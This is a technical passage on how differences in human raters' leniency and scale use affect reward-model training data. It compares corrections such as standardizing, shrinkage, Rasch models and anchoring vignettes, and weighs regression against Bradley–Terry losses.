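Here s_ji is the grade from 0 to 4 that rater j gives response i, and q_i is the response's true quality on the same scale. Subtracting 2, the middle of the scale, from q_i makes the leniency a_j the average grade that rater j gives a response of middling quality. The spread b_j is how much rater j's grade rises on average when quality rises by one. The noise e_ji averages zero. A rater with a leniency of 2 and a spread of 1 gives grades that equal true quality on average.

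A rater with a leniency of 3 and a spread of 0.5 gives a perfect response a 4, which is correct, but gives a useless response a 2 instead of a 0. Subtracting one grade from each of this rater's ratings would correct the ratings of middling responses, but the useless response would still be rated a grade too high, and the perfect one would drop to 3.

Real people roughly fit this model. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked about 3,350 online workers questions that had the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle was on a scale from 0 to 100. After allowing for error, one person's answers were close to a linear function of another's. Leniency and spread both mattered. Many demographic groups gave similar answers to questions averaging near 70 but different answers to questions averaging near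 55.

The straight line only approximates how people use the scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), another study of well-being surveys, reports experiments in which people departed mildly from linear use of the scale. A re-analysis of more than 40,000 estimates from economics papers found that such departures rarely change the sign of an effect but make the relative sizes of effects unreliable. By analogy, a linear correction is safer for deciding which of two topics gets better responses than for measuring how much better they are.

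The model also assumes that each rater's leniency and spread stay fixed. When Benjamin and colleagues questioned people again, typically seven weeks later, about half of the variance in leniency and nearly 90 percent of the variance in spread persisted. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's state also shifts during annotation. A leniency estimated at the start of a long project may therefore be partly out of date by the end.

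### Telling a lenient rater from a good set of responses

Suppose rater 1 grades two responses to prompt A and rater 2 grades two responses to prompt B. Both raters have a spread of 1, and there is no noise. Rater 1 gives a 4 and a 3, and rater 2 gives a 2 and a 1. At least two explanations fit perfectly:

| | Leniency of rater 1 | Leniency of rater 2 | Quality of A's responses | Quality of B's responses |
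|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts differ | 2 | 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| The raters differ | 3 | 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |

Infinitely many other combinations of leniency and quality fit the ratings equally well, because adding any amount c to a rater's leniency and subtracting c/b_j from the quality of every response they graded leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. This is the same problem as the free prompt offset in comparisons, except that the constant now applies to a rater and all the prompts they graded.

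Giving each rater more prompts doesn't solve the problem by itself. If rater 1 grades fifty prompts and rater 2 grades fifty others, a gap between their averages could come from how they use the scale or from the quality of the responses. A developer can attribute the gap to the raters only by assuming that the two sets of responses are equally good, which is reasonable if the prompts were assigned at random.

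Having both raters grade some of the same responses avoids that assumption. Suppose rater 2 also grades prompt A's responses and gives them a 3 and a 2. Rater 1 gave the same responses a 4 and a 3, so rater 2 is one grade stricter. Rater 1 would therefore have given prompt B's responses a 3 and a 2, where rater 2 gave them a 2 and a 1. Prompt A's responses are still better, but by one grade rather than two.

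If two raters differ in spread as well as leniency, they need to grade at least two of the same responses, and those responses must differ in quality, because one shared response can't determine both leniency and spread. If their grades are noisy, they need many more. When two raters have equal spreads and noise with standard deviation σ, the estimated difference in their leniency has a standard error of σ√(2/m), where m is the number of responses they share. If σ is 0.7 grades and they share ten responses, the standard error is about 0.3 grades, which is large on a five-grade scale.

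Two raters can be compared without sharing any responses if a chain of other raters links them, each sharing responses with the next, just as a chatbot leaderboard can rank two models that were never compared directly. Errors accumulate along the chain, so three links with an error of 0.31 each give an error of 0.54 between the raters at the ends. Having several raters per response doesn't guarantee a chain. If the same three people always work together, nothing links their team to the others, and a lenient team looks the same as a team with good prompts. The three or more raters per response in HelpSteer2 help only to the extent that the vendor mixed the groups.

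A more direct design is to have many raters grade the same items. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus as a test case. The corpus contains ratings of 50,070 social media comments by 11,143 people. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 ratings each, and the corpus's creators built the measurement scale on them.

Even when every rater scores every response, the ratings don't determine the zero point or unit of the quality scale. Developers can set both by treating the average rater as the reference, which doesn't affect selection.

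### Who grades which prompts

Suppose each prompt goes to a random rater. A reward model isn't given the rater's identity, so its best prediction is the average rating over all the raters who might have graded the response. That average is the raters' mean leniency plus their mean spread times quality, which is the same function of quality on every prompt. Differences in leniency then only add noise, which regression averages out over many prompts.

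If one rater grades all four responses to a prompt, the rater's leniency adds the same error to every grade, so averaging the grades doesn't reduce it. If leniency varies by 0.5 grades and independent noise by 0.7, the average of the four grades has an error of 0.5 from leniency and only 0.35 from independent noise. The 0.5 would remain even if the same rater graded a hundred responses to that prompt. Using more raters per prompt reduces this error, as does adding more prompts of a similar kind. A network large enough to memorise individual prompts may learn some of these errors instead of averaging them out.

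Now suppose that programmers grade code and a separate group of raters grades the Korean prompts. If the Korean raters are half a grade stricter on average, the reward model learns to score Korean responses half a grade lower. Collecting more Korean ratings from the same people reinforces this error. A single acceptance threshold will then reject Korean responses that would have passed in English. HelpSteer3's two vendors divided the work this way.

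The remedy is to link the groups. Bilingual raters could grade prompts in both languages, or both groups could grade translations of the same responses, if the translations preserve quality. Groups divided by expertise are harder to link, because someone who can't read code can't give a useful second grade to a program. Programmers could grade some general prompts, but a programmer who is strict about code may not be strict about travel advice.

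The hardest case is when every rater judges relative to the prompt. Let m(x) be the typical quality of responses to prompt x. The rating is then

$$s_{ji} = a_j + b_j\,(q_i - m(x)) + e_{ji}.$$

All raters subtract the same m(x), so two of them agree when they grade the same response. Even if their leniencies are estimated perfectly, correcting for leniency doesn't restore m(x) to the ratings. If only some raters subtract m(x), overlapping ratings will show that they disagree with the others on hard prompts, but not which group is using the scale as the developer intended.

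| How the ratings arise | What the reward model learns besides quality | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt goes to a random rater | noise, with no lasting bias toward any kind of prompt | more prompts, or more raters per prompt |
| Raters specialise by topic or language | the average leniency of each topic's raters | raters or responses shared between topics |
| Every rater judges relative to the prompt | a deduction equal to the typical quality on that prompt | information from outside these ratings |

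Correcting for raters therefore couldn't settle whether relative judging caused the near-zero between-prompt share in HelpSteer2.

### Why standardizing each rater's grades fails

A popular correction is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's grades, and often to divide by the rater's standard deviation as well. It takes one line of code and doesn't require raters to grade any of the same responses. But it assumes that every rater saw equally good responses on average.

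Suppose one rater gets two responses of true quality 3 and 4, another gets two of true quality 1 and 2, and both grade them correctly.

| | True quality | Grade | Rater's average | Centred grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, first response | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 1, second response | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Rater 2, first response | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 2, second response | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

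The ratings were perfect before centring, but afterwards a response of quality 2 outranks one of quality 3, and the two-grade gap between the pairs is gone. If each rater's pair came from one prompt, centring has removed the prompt average and left only the information a comparison would have given. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes real differences in spread. A rater who saw responses of quality 0 and 4 and one who saw responses of quality 2 and 3 both end up with scores of −1 and +1.

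Benjamin and colleagues make the same objection to standardising in survey research, where it confuses differences in how people use a scale with real differences in what they report. The problem is worst when raters specialise. If programming responses really are worse than travel advice, centring the grades of the programmers who rate them removes that difference along with any bias the programmers have.

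When responses are assigned to raters at random, centring can help once each rater has graded enough of them. It removes the rater's leniency but adds the error in that rater's average grade, which is roughly the standard deviation of the grades divided by the square root of their number. Helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27. If leniency varies by 0.3 grades from rater to rater, centring starts to help at about 18 responses per rater, since 1.27/√18 is 0.3. With four responses per rater, it replaces an error of 0.3 with one of about 0.64.

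### Shrinking each rater towards the average

Mixed models, a standard statistical tool, attribute part of a rater's unusual average to leniency, whereas centring attributes all of it and leaving the ratings unadjusted attributes none. They treat raters' leniencies as draws from a normal distribution, estimate its spread, and pull each rater's estimated leniency towards the average, more strongly when there is less evidence about that rater.

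In the example above, the raters' averages are 3.5 and 1.5, each one grade from the overall average of 2.5. Suppose that leniency has a variance of 0.25 and that the average quality of the responses a rater happens to receive has a variance of 0.75. A mixed model then attributes a quarter of each deviation to leniency, and the corrected gap between the pairs is 1.5 grades, compared with zero after centring. The true gap is 2, so the mixed model does better than centring but worse than leaving the grades alone. The split depends entirely on the two variances. A developer cannot estimate them from these four grades and has to use overlapping ratings elsewhere or random assignment.

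Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper on "per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage", applied this idea to reward models. Empirical Bayes means estimating the width of the bell curve from the same data. Raj used PRISM's 100-point ratings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line from the reward model's scores to that rater's grades. This gives the rater's own slope and offset, which correspond to spread and leniency.
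3. Estimate how much raters truly differ. The fitted slopes vary partly because of sampling error, so subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes, and use zero if the result is negative. Call the result τ². Do the same for the offsets.
4. Replace each rater's slope with ω times the rater's own slope plus (1 − ω) times the population average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V) and V is the sampling variance of that rater's slope. Treat the offsets in the same way.

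Raj estimates that offsets on PRISM have a variance of 115.7, which is a standard deviation of almost 11 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so the sampling variance of an offset estimated from n ratings is about 552/n. A rater with 6 ratings therefore gets a weight of about 0.56, and one with 144 gets 0.97. If a rater with 6 ratings grades 20 points above the population, the procedure attributes about 11 of those points to the rater.

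Raj then predicted ratings that had played no part in the fits, for 1,394 raters:

| Calibration | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line shared by all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 |

Shrinkage had 8.6 percent less error than the shared line, and most of that gain came from letting raters differ at all. Shrinkage improved on separate lines most for raters with few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line, while shrinkage beat the shared line with 5 or more. At around 3 ratings, shrinkage was worse than the shared line, so Raj recommends using the shared line until a rater has given 5 ratings.

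Shrinking only the offsets, meant to capture leniency, reduced the error by 7.5 percent, while shrinking only the slopes, meant to capture spread, reduced it by 0.7 percent. The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they held no information about the responses. This happened because Raj's implementation centres the reward scores within each rater, which makes the fitted offset that rater's average grade. Knowing that someone has averaged 80 so far helps predict their next grade, but it doesn't show whether that person is lenient or had good conversations.

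PRISM offers little help in separating a rater's use of the scale from the quality of the response, because participants rate their own conversations and no two of them rate the same response. Ratings also seem to depend on the conversation. When Raj held out one whole conversation at a time, instead of random ratings that could come from the same conversation as the ones used in fitting, the gain fell from 8.6 to 5.9 percent. Either good responses within a conversation or the rater's mood that day would produce such a drop.

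Another problem is that the calibration predicts one rater's grade from a reward score, while a developer who wants cleaner training labels needs to estimate quality from a grade. That means subtracting the rater's offset and dividing by the slope, which magnifies any error in a small slope. A grade 20 points above the offset becomes 40 points of quality if the slope is 0.5, but 100 points if a noisy fit puts the slope at 0.2.

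As long as the slopes are positive, the correction doesn't change how one rater's predicted grades rank a set of responses. The shared and shrunk calibrations therefore have the same within-prompt accuracy on PRISM, 0.683. Within-prompt accuracy benchmarks can't show whether a correction for raters has worked.

Raj also reports large failures with other base models. Training on HelpSteer2's coherence ratings increased the error by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B, but reduced it by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium. These failures are weak evidence about human raters, because the "raters" in that experiment were HelpSteer2's five attributes. The two failing models also gave nearly constant coherence predictions, which makes it hard to fit a slope, though Raj doesn't claim that this was the cause. With actual raters, in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings called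 PluriHarms, the method helped with all three base reward models Raj tried.

The type of scale is a more important limit here. PRISM and PluriHarms both use scales from 0 to 100, while MultiPref's annotators express preferences in five ordered categories. A formula that had predicted the gain on four other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points predicted a gain of 18 percent on MultiPref, but the actual gain was 0.5 percent. Raj attributes the gap to the assumption of bell-shaped variation, which ordered categories violate. HelpSteer's five grades might violate it too.

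### Raters in a Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed a family of models in which the chance of a given answer on a test depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol write it for hate-speech ratings, and for responses to prompts it becomes

$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_d - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

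where θ_i is the quality of response i, δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on attribute d (such as correctness), α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to grade k. Severity is the opposite of leniency. If a typical rater is equally likely to give a response a 2 or a 3, a rater who is stricter by 1 gives it the 3 only 27 percent of the time when choosing between those two grades.

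This model partly addresses the objection to averaging grades, because it estimates a threshold for each step up the scale instead of assuming that grades are evenly spaced. But it assumes the same spread for all raters. A rater who uses only the middle grades won't fit the model, and researchers in the Rasch tradition treat a poor fit as a sign of trouble with the rater or the questions, not as a reason to add a parameter. The model estimates quality in log-odds, so the size of the unit depends on how noisy the judgments are, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

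*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) comes closest to using a Rasch model on responses. It fits one model to human ratings of summaries and another to language models' ratings. Each model estimates the quality of each summary, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each aspect rated. Because the two models are fitted separately, each has its own zero, so a severity of 0.5 in one is not comparable with 0.5 in the other.

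Sachdeva and Boudol got around this by anchoring. They first estimated the comments' hatefulness and the items' difficulty from human ratings alone. Then they held those values fixed and estimated the severity of nine language models. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they flagged comments as hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

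A single severity for each rater turned out to be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol let each model's severity vary with the survey question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. They also let it vary with the group a comment targeted, and 82 of those 126 adjustments were significant. Every model was more likely to flag comments about Muslims than its general severity implied, and the models were generally less likely to flag comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter.

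If the leniency of people who rate chatbot responses also varies by topic, correcting for a single leniency per rater would leave some of each topic's bias in place. Estimating a separate leniency for each rater on each topic would help only if several raters had rated some of the same responses within every topic. The hate-speech results don't show how large the problem would be for helpfulness ratings, which may depend less on who the text is about.

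The Rasch analysis also found scales that weren't working despite good agreement. On questions about violence, the language models agreed well (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the estimated thresholds were out of order, so some higher grades took less hatefulness to reach than lower ones. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging such grades. For reward modelling, checking the order of the thresholds is a useful addition to kappa.

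### Shared items with a known position

Marketing researchers faced the same problem with customer satisfaction scores. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, modelled people who use only the middle or one end of a scale by giving each person a location and a scale effect. The model uses all of a person's answers together, so a long run of high answers counts as evidence of a habit. But it has no independent measure of scale use. Benjamin and colleagues object that, like standardizing, it confuses habits with real differences, since a customer who likes everything looks the same as one who always picks high numbers. With ratings of responses, this confusion is less likely if raters get random prompts and more likely if they specialise.

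King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, solved the identification problem by asking extra questions. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then used the same scale to rate several invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. In one, a man without clean drinking water can't vote, thinks no one in government cares, and suffers in silence. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in how people rate him reflect differences in how they use the scale.

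With a continuous scale and no noise, two vignettes are enough. Suppose a person's answer is a + bμ, where μ is the true level, and let the lower vignette define μ = 0 and the higher one μ = 1. The person then rates the vignettes z₁ = a and z₂ = a + b, and solving for the true level behind any other answer y gives

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}.$$

In reward modelling, the vignettes would be two fixed responses, one weak and one strong, that every rater grades. Suppose one rater gives them a 1 and a 3 and then gives a new response a 2. The new response's rescaled score is 0.5, halfway between the anchors. A stricter rater gives the anchors a 0 and a 2 and also gives the new response a 2. Its rescaled score is then 1, level with the strong anchor.

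Correction reversed a result in King and colleagues' data. In surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government. But 40 percent of them rated themselves below the man who suffers in silence, and after correction the Mexican respondents had more say. King and colleagues used a simpler version of the correction here, which only records whether each person's self-rating is below, equal to or above their rating of each vignette. It requires no assumption about the spacing of grades, but the result is ambiguous unless everyone ranks the vignettes in the same order.

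The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the question of interest. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, apart from random error. *Slipping anchor?* tested both assumptions on English survey data about older people's mobility and cognitive functioning. The main test rejected response consistency for both mobility and cognitive functioning, but a weaker test did not reject it for cognitive functioning. A necessary condition for vignette equivalence failed for both.

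Response consistency seems more plausible for rating chatbot responses than for health surveys. People may judge an invented patient differently from themselves, but raters score anchor responses and ordinary responses as the same kind of thing. The assumption could still fail if raters recognise the anchors as a test and take more care with them. Vignette equivalence will depend on the prompt. Raters should agree about an arithmetic answer with an obvious mistake, but one rater may find a poem moving and another find it sentimental, and this difference in taste would then look like a difference in leniency.

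King and colleagues also offer a version in which only a sample of respondents rates the vignettes, and a model predicts everyone else's use of the scale from characteristics such as age or country. This works for differences between groups but not between individuals. In Benjamin and colleagues' data, demographics explained only 7 percent of the variance in leniency and 14 percent in spread. Similarly, Raj found that gender was the only one of six characteristics in PRISM reliably linked to a rater's offset, and it explained under 2 percent of the variance. Correcting for individual raters therefore requires each of them to grade the anchors.

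Benjamin and colleagues used 18 calibration questions, nine about pictures and nine about invented situations, to measure how each person used the scale. They took the average answer to each question as the common scale and fitted a line from those averages to each person's answers. Leniency had a standard deviation of 7.9 points out of 100, and 95 percent of people had spreads between 0.4 and 1.6. The same real difference could therefore produce a gap four times as large on one person's scale as on another's.

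Even 18 questions gave only rough estimates for individuals, with a typical standard error of 4.1 points for leniency and 0.27 for spread. By the shrinkage formula in Raj's procedure, those errors justify a weight of about 0.8 on a person's own leniency and 0.56 on their own spread. Benjamin and colleagues advise against correcting individual answers from so few questions, because dividing by a poorly estimated spread produces extreme values. They estimate corrected averages and correlations for whole groups instead. (The paper isn't final. According to The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public review, the researchers regard it as an interim version.)

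When raters specialise, a developer needs group estimates, because a topic's bias is the average leniency of its raters. With 100 raters per language, the calibration error in a group's average leniency would be about a tenth of the error for an individual rater, or 0.4 points out of 100. Calibration would take a moderate number of extra ratings. If each of HelpSteer2's 1,000 or so raters had graded 20 shared responses, they would have added 20,000 ratings to the roughly 64,000 that the researchers kept.

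Choosing a topic for the shared responses is harder. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in how people use a scale is common to all kinds of question, and the rest depends on the kind. Someone's leniency on grey circles therefore only partly predicts their leniency on happiness. Similarly, anchors about general topics would correct only part of the programmers' bias on code. Anchors about code would measure that bias more fully, but they wouldn't link the programmers to the travel-advice raters, who couldn't grade them.

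## Training a reward model on ratings

Reward models usually learn from ratings by regression. The model has the same architecture as one trained on comparisons, but it is trained to predict each response's rating. The ratings therefore give a target for the level of each score as well as for the order of the responses.

### The loss and its two parts

Suppose a prompt has n rated responses, and response j has score r_j and rating h_j. The squared-error loss is the average squared difference between them:

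$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2.$$

Write e_j = r_j − h_j for the error on response j, and put a bar over a letter for its average over the prompt's responses. The average of a set of squares equals their variance plus the square of their mean, so the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2}_{\text{within-prompt error}} + \underbrace{(\bar r - \bar h)^2}_{\text{level error}}.$$

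The within-prompt error is zero when the gaps between scores match the gaps between ratings, and the level error is zero when the prompt's average score matches its average rating. The table shows both errors for two responses rated 4 and 2, along with the Bradley–Terry loss for preferring the first.

| Scores | Within-prompt error | Level error | Squared-error loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
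| 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 13, 11 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 0.13 |
| 3.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Scores of 3 and 1 are each one grade too low, so the within-prompt error is 0 and the level error is 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for the first three rows because it depends only on the gap between the two scores, which is 2 in each row.

The within-prompt error also fixes the spread of the scores, because it reaches zero only when the score gap equals the gap in grades. In the first section's poetry example, differing tastes shrank the Bradley–Terry gap to 1.0. Regression would put the two poems 2.0 apart, the same as two arithmetic answers that are two grades apart.

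Regression can only reproduce the levels that the raters used. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that if one adds an offset to all of a prompt's scores, the expected loss grows with the squared distance between the prompt-level parts of the scores and the ratings. Training therefore pulls the prompt-level part of the scores towards that of the ratings, whatever it is. If raters grade relative to each prompt, a regression model learns to give every prompt about the same average score.

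### What the trained model outputs

Raters disagree about the same response, but the model has to output one number for it. If half the raters would give a response a 4 and the other half a 0, a score of r has an expected squared error of ½(r − 4)² + ½r², which is smallest at r = 2. A well-trained regression model therefore outputs the expected rating of a response, given its text.

More precisely, the model outputs the expected label, which differs from the expected rating if the developer has filtered the ratings. Suppose 70 percent of raters would give a reply a 4 and the rest a 0, so its expected rating is 2.8. HelpSteer2's filtering labels such a reply with the grade that most of its raters (up to five) chose. That label is a 4 about 84 percent of the time, so the model learns to output about 3.3. Filtering therefore pushes scores on divisive prompts away from the middle of the scale.

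A reward model's limited knowledge pulls its scores the other way, towards the average. Suppose half of all answers to arithmetic questions are right, as are half of all answers to obscure legal questions. Raters look up the facts and give right answers a 4 and wrong ones a 0. The reward model can check the arithmetic, but it judges legal answers correctly only three times in four.

| | Answer that looks right to the model | Answer that looks wrong to the model |
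|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic question | 4 | 0 |
| Legal question | 3 | 1 |

A legal answer that looks right has a 75 percent chance of being a 4, so its expected rating is 3. The model's scores on legal questions have half the spread of the ratings, while its scores on arithmetic have the full spread.

The less of the variation in ratings the model can predict, the more compressed its scores are. If it can predict a fraction R² of the variance, the standard deviation of its scores is R times that of the ratings. In the legal example, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, so R² is 0.25. Because R² differs between kinds of prompt, no single rescaling can undo the compression for all of them.

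The model pulls scores towards the average rating of responses that look alike to it, which isn't necessarily the overall average. If it can recognise a legal question, the average score of legal answers will still match their average rating. But if most legal answers in the training data were wrong, the model will give a correct one a low score too, because it relies on the ratings of similar responses.

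This is fine if the developer wants to keep the responses with the best average rating. Choosing the highest expected ratings is then the best strategy for the information available, so a certain 4 should beat a likely one. But accepting everything above 3.5 would let through every correct arithmetic answer and no legal answers. Reinforcement learning would also push a language model much less strongly towards right answers on legal questions. A right arithmetic answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one. A right legal answer looks right only three times in four, so it scores 2.5 on average, just 1 point more than a wrong one.

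Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found compression in six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. For each model, they fitted a straight line from scores to human helpfulness ratings on some prompts and applied it to others. On HelpSteer, R² was between 0.18 and 0.40, so the converted scores had only 42 to 63 percent of the ratings' spread. Some shrinkage is proper, because a score should leave out individual raters' random error. But if 62 percent of the variation in single ratings is real, which is one of the estimates they take from HelpSteer2's raters, the scores still have only about 54 to 80 percent of the proper spread.

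The levels are also compressed. The variance between prompts was 0.09 to 0.16 in the converted scores, compared with 0.22 in the human ratings. Reward models can also add differences between prompts that the raters didn't report. On HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly vary between prompts, but the variance in the converted scores was 0.13 to 0.19. These figures cover whole datasets, so they don't show how much the compression differs between, say, legal and arithmetic prompts.

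### Ordinal regression

Squared error treats grades as quantities. Giving a 2 to a response rated 4 costs four times as much as giving it a 3, and the step from 0 to 1 counts the same as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression avoids these assumptions in training by replacing one question about the grade with a chain of yes-or-no questions. On a scale with K grades, the model outputs K − 1 probabilities, each the chance that the rating y is above grade k. Peng and colleagues use this loss, with K = 4, to train a reward model on users' reactions:

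$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝟙(y > k) is 1 if the rating is above k and 0 if it isn't. A rating of 3 is above 1 and 2, but not above 3. If the model gives these three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8, or about 0.84. The score is one plus the sum of the probabilities, which is 2.7 here.

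The ordinal loss depends only on which grades the rating exceeds, so renumbering the top grade from 4 to 10 wouldn't change it. With squared error, the same change would pull scores towards 10. The simple sum still treats the steps between grades as equal, as the first section explained, but the developer can choose other weights after training without collecting new ratings.

The first section's two invented replies show what this adds. All raters gave the padded answer a 2, while half gave the honest reply about the share price a 4 and half gave it a 0. Squared error leads to a score of 2 for both. Ordinal regression on the scale from 0 to 4 gives these probabilities:

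| | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Plain sum | Sum with the lower two steps worth 1.5 and the upper two 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Honest reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The "above 1" column is the probability of a grade of 2 or more, which counted as acceptable in that example. One trained model can therefore give both an expected rating and an acceptability score. The weighted sum suits a developer who cares more about avoiding useless answers than about turning good answers into excellent ones.

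Ordinal regression still assumes that "above 2" means the same thing on every prompt, so relative grading affects it just as it affects squared error. It doesn't prevent compression either. When the text gives little information, each probability moves towards its average frequency, and their sum moves towards the average grade. A model that learns each threshold separately can also give a response a higher chance of exceeding 3 than of exceeding 2, which is impossible. One remedy is to give each response a single hidden score and use the same increasing thresholds for all responses. This prevents the error but assumes that one set of thresholds fits every response, as the Rasch model does.

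### Regression against Bradley–Terry in 2024

Because HelpSteer2 had both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, Wang and colleagues could use it in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare training on ratings directly with training on comparisons. They started every run from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench.

They tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The ordinary version ignores how strongly annotators preferred the better response. The margin version subtracts the preference strength m (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better") from the score gap inside the logistic function. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m, so a "much better" preference counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores changes none of the three losses.

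| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

Regression and the scaled Bradley–Terry loss are effectively tied. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93 has a sampling error of about half a point. For each run Wang and colleagues also tested up to four saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best, which adds some luck to every figure. Combining the methods gave the highest score in the table. When they turned the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage instead of the real comparisons, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone.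 The gain therefore seems to come from what the comparisons add to the ratings, such as preferences between responses with the same grade. (A further step, which exaggerated the change that the second stage had made to the model's weights, raised the score to 94.1. In October 2024 this was the highest score of more than 140 reward models.)

After regression, a model's scores lie between about 0 and 4, but nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss used in the second stage keeps them there. On RewardBench's responses, the final 94.1 model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The reverse order ends with regression, which does fix levels, but it scored worse than regression from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a Bradley–Terry model's scores start far outside the 0 to 4 range, which makes the early losses very large. Most of that early loss is level error.

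Wang and colleagues conclude that regression models suit filtering by an absolute threshold and Bradley–Terry models suit only relative filtering. Their evidence is that regression scores usually stay within 0 to 4 and that each grade has a meaning. These properties are necessary for comparing scores across prompts, but not sufficient. A model that gave every prompt's best response a 4 and its worst a 0 would also stay in range, but its 4s wouldn't be comparable across prompts. They also point out that a response that the final model scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. That by itself isn't a fault, since the better answer to a hard question can be as poor as the worse answer to an easy one.

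RewardBench can't settle the question, because it measures only within-prompt accuracy. If one picked a random number between −10 and 10 for each prompt and added it to all of the regression model's scores on that prompt, the model would still get 93.0, but a threshold shared across prompts would be useless. The benchmark may even favour models with worse levels, because training that also tries to reduce the level error may improve the order less.

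### Training with the right levels, the wrong levels or none

Comparing regression with Bradley–Terry changes several things at once, including the shape of the loss and the unit of the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the level part by training three versions of the same model that differ only in the target for a prompt's average score:

- **Correct means.** The target is the prompt's own average rating, so the loss is ordinary squared error.
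- **Permuted means.** The target is the average rating of another prompt, chosen by shuffling the averages once. The loss has the same form and the targets have the same overall distribution, but they no longer tell the model anything about the prompt.
- **Omitted means.** The loss is the within-prompt error alone, so levels are free, as under Bradley–Terry.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four rated responses. They trained each version five times at each size, using different random seeds, and the three versions shared the same starting weights and data order within each seed. They then scored the responses to 1,123 prompts not used in training, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores across all prompts, and averaged the human ratings of those responses.

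| Size and targets | Average rating of kept responses | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| 1.7B, permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| 1.7B, omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 |
| 0.6B, correct means | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| 0.6B, permuted means | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| 0.6B, omitted means | 3.202 | 0.742 |
| Random selection | 2.850 | |
| Selection by the ratings themselves | 3.808 | |

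At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct-mean model selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those the omitted-mean model selected (interval 0.072 to 0.160), and 0.111 points higher than those the permuted-mean model selected. At 0.6 billion parameters, the gains were 0.095 and 0.122, respectively. All four gains were positive for each of the five seeds, and the intervals account for random variation across both seeds and test prompts. Gains on HelpSteer's separate validation prompts were similar, between 0.082 and 0.124.

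The omitted-mean model had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes. At the larger size it scored 0.761, against 0.753 for the correct-mean model. The gap could be chance, but the correct-mean model selected better across prompts without ordering responses to the same prompt any better, so its gain must come from the levels of its scores. A developer choosing among the three models on a within-prompt benchmark would have picked the omitted-mean model.

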